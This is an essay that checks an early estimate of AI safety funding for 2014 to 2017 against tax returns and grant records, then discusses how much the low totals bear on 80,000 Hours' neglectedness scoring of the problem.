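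| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $1,149,941 | 65% |
| Outreach | $105,570 | 6% |
| Fundraising | $69,133 | 4% |
| Remainder, mostly management | $440,092 | 25% |

If only MIRI's research programme counts as technical spending, Farquhar's technical subtotal for 2016 is $0.6 million too high. But if management and fundraising costs are split proportionally between research and outreach, research makes up 92% of MIRI's spending. The outreach line also includes work that many people would call technical, such as six research workshops and a month-long series of talks on making AI robust and beneficial. Farquhar's labelling of MIRI's spending as technical was therefore a fair approximation.

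The return also shows that total spending can be a misleading measure of growth. MIRI spent only 7% more in 2016 than in 2015, but its spending on pay and benefits rose 51%, from $0.73 million to $1.10 million, while its other costs fell.

For 2014, the contributions on MIRI's tax return are within a dollar of the $1,237,557 that Open Philanthropy listed as revenue. Total revenue was lower, at $1.13 million, because MIRI lost about $129,000 on sales of assets.

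The gap between MIRI's donations and its spending grew much wider in 2017, when its revenue was $5.94 million, almost three times its spending, according to ProPublica. The *Timeline of AI safety* attributes a number of that year's gifts to rising cryptocurrency prices. MIRI spent $3.66 million in 2018 and $6.05 million in 2019, so an estimate based on its 2017 income would have shown a level of spending that it did not reach until 2019.

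### CFAR

Farquhar was right to suspect that his $1 million guess for CFAR was too low. According to ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, CFAR spent $1.80 million in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality general support* describes the grant he cited beside the guess as $1,035,000 over two years, or about half a million dollars a year. He may have counted the whole grant in 2017, or rounded up the $920,000 that CFAR spent in 2015.

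More accurate accounts don't settle how much of CFAR's budget belongs in the total. If we counted all of it every year and kept Farquhar's other figures, the totals for 2014 to 2017 would be $2.57 million, $4.20 million, $7.81 million and $10.87 million. That is about a fourfold increase, compared with almost sixfold in his own figures.

### FHI and CHAI

FHI and CHAI were parts of universities and did not file their own returns. The best later figure for FHI is from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) put its annual revenue and expenses at around £1 million each. Good Ventures' *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of £1,620,452, worth $1,995,425 at the time. At that exchange rate, £1 million was about $1.23 million.

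This is close to Farquhar's $1.20 million for 2016, but only if nearly all of the Future of Humanity Institute's work was on AI safety. It is far below his $1.80 million for 2017. But the institute reported in its review of 2016 that it had grown by a third that year, and growing by another third would have brought its spending to about $1.64 million.

The comparison also depends on whether the £1 million included the research centre that FHI shared with Cambridge. If it did not, the comparison is with Farquhar's forecast of $1.30 million for FHI's general budget alone, and that forecast looks about right.

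The new grant would not have raised spending by $2 million in 2017, because FHI planned to add £1 million of it to its reserves and use the rest to support junior staff. The award also notionally included an earlier grant for work on biosecurity, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as AI safety funding.

The estimate for CHAI is harder to check, because the size of Open Philanthropy's grant is weak evidence of how quickly the centre hired. Farquhar's figure for 2017 is still a guess.

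### OpenAI's accounts

The gap between what is known and what is needed for the tally is largest in the OpenAI row. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows that OpenAI spent $11.24 million in 2016 and $28.67 million in 2017. Farquhar's $0.45 million was 4% of the 2016 total and 1.6% of the 2017 total.

The returns don't show whether those shares are right, because they include safety research in a single programme line. That line is $10.55 million in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2016)* and $28.46 million in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2017)*.

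Later records suggest that Farquhar's estimate of $300,000 per researcher was too low for OpenAI. In 2016 OpenAI spent $1.69 in total for every dollar of salary, so $300,000 would have covered a salary of about $178,000. Dario Amodei, presumably one of the two people in Farquhar's note, earned $384,167 in 2018. If OpenAI's safety researchers had each been paid that much, they would have cost about $650,000 each at the same ratio, and Farquhar's entry for one and a half people would have been nearly $1 million.

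This check is rough because Amodei was a research director by 2018 and may have earned less in 2016, and safety researchers may have used less computing than their colleagues. In any case, the correction would add only about $0.5 million to the 2016 total.

Farquhar's 2015 entry of $0.15 million for OpenAI is more clearly wrong. In its registration with California's attorney general, OpenAI (2017) gave 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets, so it had no money of its own to spend in 2015. Removing the entry lowers that year's total to $3.13 million.

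The returns also show that OpenAI received $47 million in contributions in 2016 and 2017 together, less than 5% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. By the end of 2019 the non-profit had received about $131 million. Counting the full pledges as funding through 2019 would have overstated the total more than sevenfold, even before excluding any work that wasn't on safety.

### The $30 million grant

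In March 2017, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million total was more than four times the $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, and about three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field in 2017.

Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, but OpenAI could spend the money on any of its activities. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a proposal for general support. At the time, OpenAI worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI.

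Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do. Staff expected the partnership to do more good than the money.

They also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano (who seem to be the two people behind Farquhar's OpenAI entry) both advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

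The next table adds different shares of the first year's $10 million to the sum of Farquhar's 2017 rows. The calculated totals are in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes that all the extra safety work was technical.

| Share of the $10 million counted | Added | Total for 2017 | Technical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.07 | 5.67 |
| 1.6%, Farquhar's share of OpenAI's spending | 0.16 | 10.23 | 5.83 |
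| A quarter | 2.50 | 12.57 | 8.17 |
| All | 10.00 | 20.07 | 15.67 |

The first two rows fit Farquhar's definition best. A quarter of the money would have paid for about eight extra safety researchers at his rate, or about four at $650,000 each. That is several times the 0.5 to 1.5 people he had found there a few months earlier. Counting all the money would treat ordinary AI research as safety work because of who paid for it.

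A figure between these could be justified if Karnofsky's presence on the board led OpenAI to do more safety research, because the grant would then have bought safety work that doesn't show up as a share of the budget. But that work would be an effect of the grant, and a spending total should include it only when OpenAI paid someone to do it. Even the 1.6% may count some money twice, since part of the grant could have paid for researchers already in Farquhar's row.

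Counting grants in full in the year they were awarded would make a much larger difference. The 2017 total would then be about $40 million, including $30 million from a single grant to an organisation that mostly worked on something else.

### Open Philanthropy's other grants

The OpenAI grant was unusually large, but Open Philanthropy was also becoming a major funder of organisations that Farquhar had counted. These are its main known awards to them in 2016 and 2017, together with the OpenAI grant:

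| Recipient | Awarded | Amount ($m) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 2016 | 5.50 | Launch of the centre |
| MIRI | 2016 | 0.50 | General support |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | 30.00 | General support over three years |
| FHI | March 2017 | 2.00 | Reserves and junior staff |
| MIRI | October 2017 | 3.75 | General support over three years |

The awards total $6 million for 2016 and $35.7 million for 2017. Both sums are minimums because they leave out the grants to Yoshua Bengio's group and to CFAR. Open Philanthropy also supported a collaboration between CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that helps university research groups.

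Without OpenAI, the 2017 awards come to about $5.7 million, and little of that could have paid for work in the same year. FHI set aside more than 60% of its grant as reserves. MIRI's grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, came in October and averages $1.25 million a year. That annual amount was more than half of what MIRI spent in 2017, so the grant mattered a great deal to MIRI's plans for 2018 and after, though it has very little bearing on Farquhar's forecast.

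Other new money arrived in 2017. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the launch of BERI, whose grants programme had funding from Jaan Tallinn, and of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on the long-term future. These would raise actual spending, as would the items Farquhar knowingly left out of his forecast, although it usually takes some time for a new grantmaker's recipients to start spending.

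### The forecast with the records filled in

Replacing Farquhar's forecasts for MIRI, CFAR and FHI with the later figures gives a 2017 total of about $10.3 million, if FHI's spending stayed at £1 million and included the shared centre. Keeping his forecast for FHI gives $10.9 million. Both totals are close to the $10.07 million in his spreadsheet and his headline figure of $10.5 million.

The figures agree partly because errors cancel out. CFAR spent $0.8 million more than Wiblin expected, and FHI may have spent up to $0.6 million less. Without CFAR, the total is between $8.5 million and $9.1 million, about what Wiblin published.

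About half of the forecast remains untested, mainly the entries for the companies, the new university centres and the FLI grants. The most important of these is the $1.5 million entry for DeepMind, and company-wide accounts would be no more help in checking it than they are for OpenAI.

### Later reconstructions

Later writers have mostly added new years and kept Farquhar's figures for the old ones. The clearest example is a 2023 overview of AI safety funding, revised in January 2025, which cites his article as past work but gives its total for 2017 as about $9 million, perhaps by leaving out CFAR, as Wiblin probably did.

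The overview calculates its yearly figures by adding up grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders. It estimates company spending separately, by multiplying the size of each safety team by a cost per person of $300,000 to $600,000. Farquhar used the same method with lower rates.

A count of this kind would be a poor check on his totals even if it went back to 2014. It records multi-year grants in the year they were awarded, so the $30 million for OpenAI could appear as a single year's safety funding. Its yearly series also leaves out companies and many individual donors, so much of MIRI's early income would be missing.

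Two other estimates are for later years, so neither is a new measurement of 2014 to 2017. 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and Toby Ord's 2020 book gives a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

The overview's figures for 2023 add up to roughly $110 million, about 16 times Farquhar's total for 2016. The sum consists of $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, and $32 million for safety teams at four companies. The overview covers research to reduce risks from advanced AI, a scope close to Farquhar's, but the sum mixes grants with estimated spending and is now three years old.

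## Did the small totals show that the work was neglected?

The small totals were good evidence that few people were deliberately working on the problem. They were weaker evidence that extra money would do an unusual amount of good. By 2017 researchers were scarcer than funding, and the counts left out research with other aims that might also have made AI safer. Most errors in the estimates were far too small to affect 80,000 Hours' ranking of the problem.

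### From a small total to a score

The case for working on neglected problems depends on diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each extra dollar or researcher achieves less than the one before. If hardly anyone has started, the best opportunities should still be available. Wiblin applied this to AI safety in 2017, telling readers to expect quite rapid progress because "the easiest and most useful discoveries" were still to be made. 80,000 Hours had called the work "mostly neglected" the year before, and Karnofsky had given high neglectedness as one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making it a priority.

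Twelve days after Farquhar published his tally, 80,000 Hours announced a new way of scoring problems in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017). The details are in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where its staff break the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

- Scale is the good that people would do by solving the whole problem.
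- Solvability is the share of the problem that they would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness depends on how large an increase the extra dollar represents. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million, but only 1% for a field that spends $100 million.

Multiplying the factors gives the good done per extra dollar. Each has a logarithmic scale on which two points mean a factor of ten, so staff can add the scores instead of multiplying. These are the main steps for neglectedness:

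| Score | Direct spending per year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |

On the 80,000 Hours neglectedness scale, Wiblin's $10 million a year scores 8 out of 12, the same score he gives in his profile. For amounts between the scale's steps, the score is 22 minus twice the base-10 logarithm of yearly spending in dollars. His other figure, fewer than 100 people, scores 8 or slightly more. When the spending and staffing columns give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one.

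Wiblin also gave AI safety 15 out of 16 for scale and 4 out of 8 for solvability, bringing the total to 27. By 80,000 Hours' conversion table, an extra person working on a problem with that score reduces the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points. His own estimates are consistent with that figure. He put the risk at between 1% and 10% and thought that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of it, or between 0.0001 and 0.001 points for each of 100 new people. However, 80,000 Hours advised readers not to put weight on the absolute figures.

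All of this assumes that returns are logarithmic, so that raising funding from $10 million to $20 million solves as much of a problem as raising it from $100 million to $200 million. 80,000 Hours thought this was the most likely pattern.

### Errors large enough to matter

The next table shows how the neglectedness score changes with the total. The scores are calculated from the formula above.

| Yearly total | What it represents | Score | Change |
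|---|---|---|---|
| $5.67 million | Farquhar's technical rows for 2017 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| $9 million | Wiblin's main text | 8.1 | +0.1 |
| $10 million | Wiblin's summary table | 8.0 | – |
| $20 million | The 2017 forecast plus the whole first year of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | 7.4 | −0.6 |
| $40 million | The 2017 total with grants counted in full when awarded | 6.8 | −1.2 |
| $100 million | Ten times the published figure | 6.0 | −2.0 |

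80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems were at least four points apart, and treated a gap of three points or less as a close call. One point is a factor of about 3.2, so a true total of $32 million would have cut a four-point lead to three points, which counted as a close call.

The bookkeeping errors in the tally are too small to change the score much. The double count at MIRI and the early start date for DeepMind's new staff each involve less than $1 million, and an error of $1 million in a total of $10 million changes the score by less than a tenth of a point. Only a different definition of the field, or a different rule about when to count grants, could change it by a point or more.

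An error of a point or two would have changed AI's place only if other problems were close to it. In the 2016 ranking, AI came first of ten areas. It was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Funding alone could close that gap of more than six points only if spending on AI safety were above $10 billion a year. But an error of one or two points might have put promoting effective altruism or research on how to set priorities above AI, since both also had the full "recommended" label.

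The other two scores were less certain than the one for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' scale gives 14 points for removing a 1% risk of extinction and 16 for removing a 10% risk, and Wiblin's 15 is halfway between. The range he gave for the risk could therefore change the score by two points, as much as a tenfold error in funding. The total would also have been two points lower if doubling the effort removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, and nobody had data on how much it would remove.

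An error in the funding estimate would not necessarily change the summed score by as much as it changed the neglectedness score, either. Suppose Wiblin pictured another $10 million when he judged what doubling the effort would do. If he then learned that the field actually spent $40 million, doubling would mean another $40 million, which should solve more of the problem. With logarithmic returns, his solvability score would rise by about 1.0 point, offsetting most of the 1.2 points lost on neglectedness.

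Differences in scale seem to have mattered more. OmariZi asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, why factory farming ranked below other problems. Someone replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours said that factory farming scored much like AI on neglectedness and solvability, but that the scale of the AI problem was 100 to 1,000 times larger.

By 2023, funding of roughly $110 million would have put the neglectedness score at 5.9, about two points lower than in Wiblin's profile. Yet 80,000 Hours has ranked AI among its top issues since 2016. This is evidence that two points would have made no difference in 2017, but it is weak, because staff also came to think that very capable AI might arrive within a decade, which made the problem more urgent.

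People could accept the low totals and still rank other problems higher. In *Best problems to work on?*, a self-described transhumanist considered scale, neglectedness and solvability, and ranked AI third among threats to humanity's survival, after nuclear war and biotechnology. He thought AI might still come first for research groups such as FHI, which could do something about its neglect.

### The research outside the count

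Farquhar's rule about motives could have caused a much larger error, because some of the research he left out had far more funding than a typical FLI grant.

The Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, is a good example. It paid several teams to build learning systems that could explain themselves to their users. According to XAITK, a website about the programme's software tools, DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited proposals in August 2016, so researchers and officials knew about the programme before Farquhar published. Gunning's progress presentation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), listed questions that users need to be able to answer and that a safety researcher might well have asked too, including when a system fails, when to trust it and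 how to correct an error.

Two of the awards give an idea of the money involved:

- Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, led a team that included Brown University and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. Its contract was worth close to $8 million over four years, or about $2 million a year. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, reported it that June.
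- Shane Mueller won $808,450 over four years to study how people reason about explanations, as recorded in Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017). That is about $0.2 million a year.

Together they come to about $2.2 million a year, slightly more than MIRI spent in 2017 and nearly 40% of Farquhar's technical forecast. Adding a full year of both to the $10 million would still lower the neglectedness score by less than 0.2 points. (Since the awards came in spring 2017, even less of the money belongs in that year.)

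The whole programme was larger, and it was only one source of funding for such work. Ten contracts the size of the one led by Charles River Analytics would cost $20 million a year and lower the score to 7.0. Lowering it to 6 would take $90 million a year of excluded research, or 45 such contracts running at once. This is possible on a loose definition of relevant research, because universities, companies and governments were all paying for work on reliable software and learning systems, but nobody had added up their spending.

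One reply is that most of this research was not aimed at advanced AI. Gunning's presentation was about the systems of the time and their uses in areas such as medicine, finance and defence. A method that helps an analyst understand an image classifier may not help with a system that is more capable than the analyst and has an incentive to mislead. Farquhar's own reply was that the relevance of such research was hard to assess. That justifies leaving it out of a list of budgets, but it doesn't show that the omitted funding was small.

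80,000 Hours had a more general answer, which was to count only resources that people intended for the problem. Its staff had previously tried to include effort that might help by accident, but gave this up as impractical. In the new scoring, unintended help would affect solvability instead, because doubling the deliberate effort achieves less when others have already tried many of the promising ideas.

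Suppose a field has $10 million of deliberate spending and $90 million of equally useful research with other aims. Counting all $100 million lowers the neglectedness score from 8 to 6. Counting only the deliberate spending leaves the score at 8, but doubling that spending raises the total only from $100 million to $110 million. With logarithmic returns, this solves about 14% as much of the problem as doubling everything would, so the solvability score falls by 1.7 points. The two methods give almost the same answer, as 80,000 Hours said they should.

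The answer works only if whoever scores solvability makes the adjustment. In his note on that score, Wiblin wrote only that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, so it is unclear whether he allowed for research like DARPA's. The adjustment can also be large. 80,000 Hours gave ageing as an example of a problem where few people work on the causes directly and most of the progress probably comes from other biomedical research. If mainstream computer science was likewise producing most of the progress on AI safety, the low totals were a poor guide to how much useful work was being done.

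Applying Farquhar's rule strictly would also exclude the 12 FLI projects on familiar kinds of AI system, which would raise the 2016 score by only 0.1. Applying a broad rule to everyone could lower it by a point or more. The totals are therefore much better evidence that few people were working on superintelligence than that few were working on reliable AI.

### Money and researchers

Farquhar measured the field by its funding because funding is more objective and easier to assess than the alternatives. He acknowledged in the Centre for Effective Altruism article that other measures, such as the number of people working in it or what they produced, might matter more.

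In his profile, Wiblin scored neglectedness by money, but he also wrote that technical research had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers", and he expected more large funders to arrive. If money was in surplus, another dollar would have done little for technical research, however small the total was. The total may have been small partly because funders could not find enough people to support, which would fit Open Philanthropy's shortage of ready grants in 2016.

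This is a bigger problem for donors than for the people 80,000 Hours was advising, most of whom were choosing a career. Suppose that effective effort is the square root of the product of money and the number of researchers, and that returns to effort are logarithmic. Total value is then the sum of one term for money and one for researchers, so the value of an extra researcher depends only on how many researchers there already are. In this model, Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI made further donations less valuable but did not change the case for becoming a safety researcher.

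Technical research also looks slightly more neglected by headcount than by money. The rough estimate for 2016, at most about 33 full-time equivalents, would score 9.0 on the staff column, compared with 8.5 for the $5.67 million forecast for 2017. The table matches $10 million with 100 people, or $100,000 each, but a researcher at MIRI or one of the companies cost $250,000 to $300,000, so the money paid for fewer people than the table implies.

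The surplus was not spread evenly. Wiblin wrote that less conventional groups without access to academic grants, such as MIRI, still had funding gaps. He therefore thought it reasonable for people poorly suited to research to take an ordinary job and donate part of their salary. MIRI's gap did not last long, given its large income in 2017. A donor could not have learned from a single total for the field which groups were short of money or for how long.

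### Objections to the framework

Some critics of 80,000 Hours rejected the idea that low spending on a problem is much of a guide to whether people should work on it. They argued that a problem can be short of money because people have looked into it and found better things to do. They also argued that an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid a market because investors had just put a lot of money into it. 80,000 Hours accepted part of this criticism, and advised readers to treat neglect as a good sign only when other people had bad reasons for neglecting the problem.

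One possible good reason for spending little on AI safety was timing. If human-level AI was hundreds of years away, its designers might use completely different methods, making the research of 2017 obsolete. Wiblin replied that surveys of computer scientists suggested perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and that this was enough to justify starting. 80,000 Hours also argued that society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations, so people who care more about them should expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on forecasts and values, not on the funding totals.

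Other critics wanted to skip the three factors and estimate directly what an extra dollar would do. Neglectedness is then one of many things that affect the answer, and a short look at a particular project may be more informative than the size of the whole field. Direct estimates work well for mosquito nets, where studies show what a given sum achieves. They are much harder to make for original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Guessing what a field could do if it doubled in size is somewhat easier than guessing the effect of another $1,000.

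Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, pointed out a tension in this defence. If the three factors are defined precisely enough, their product equals the expected value of the work, but then they are no longer a rule of thumb, and people probably don't apply them that way. 80,000 Hours certainly relied heavily on judgement in its rankings. Its policy, quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, was to have one person gather views from inside and outside the organisation and decide its position.

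The score also depends on how the problem is defined. In an extreme case, the problem could be helping a single poor person who receives no aid. That problem is completely neglected, yet helping this person does no more good than helping their neighbour. 80,000 Hours warned that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that someone with a motive could define a problem to make it look more pressing. It recommended using the same definition for scale and neglectedness.

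AI safety gains half a point when only technical work counts. But if a technical solution would remove 57% of the risk and the rest depends on policy, the scale score falls by half a point, which cancels the gain. Combining the $5.67 million with the whole risk from AI would therefore overstate the case. Wiblin avoided this mistake because his $9 million covered both research and action.

Finally, returns may not diminish as the scoring assumes. Starting work on a new problem requires groundwork, as Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, found with animal welfare issues such as baitfish and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. He had seen the neglect of these issues as an advantage, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that returns might increase in very small fields. But AI safety was probably past that stage by 2017, when MIRI and FHI were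 both more than a decade old.

A harder objection to answer is that some problems yield most of their benefit only when completely solved. If a partly safe superintelligence is almost as dangerous as an unsafe one, the first $10 million of research is worth no more than the last, because the benefit depends on all of it. Wiblin thought that the control problem might require insights that have to come one after another. That would have been a good reason to start early, but it had little to do with how small the field was.
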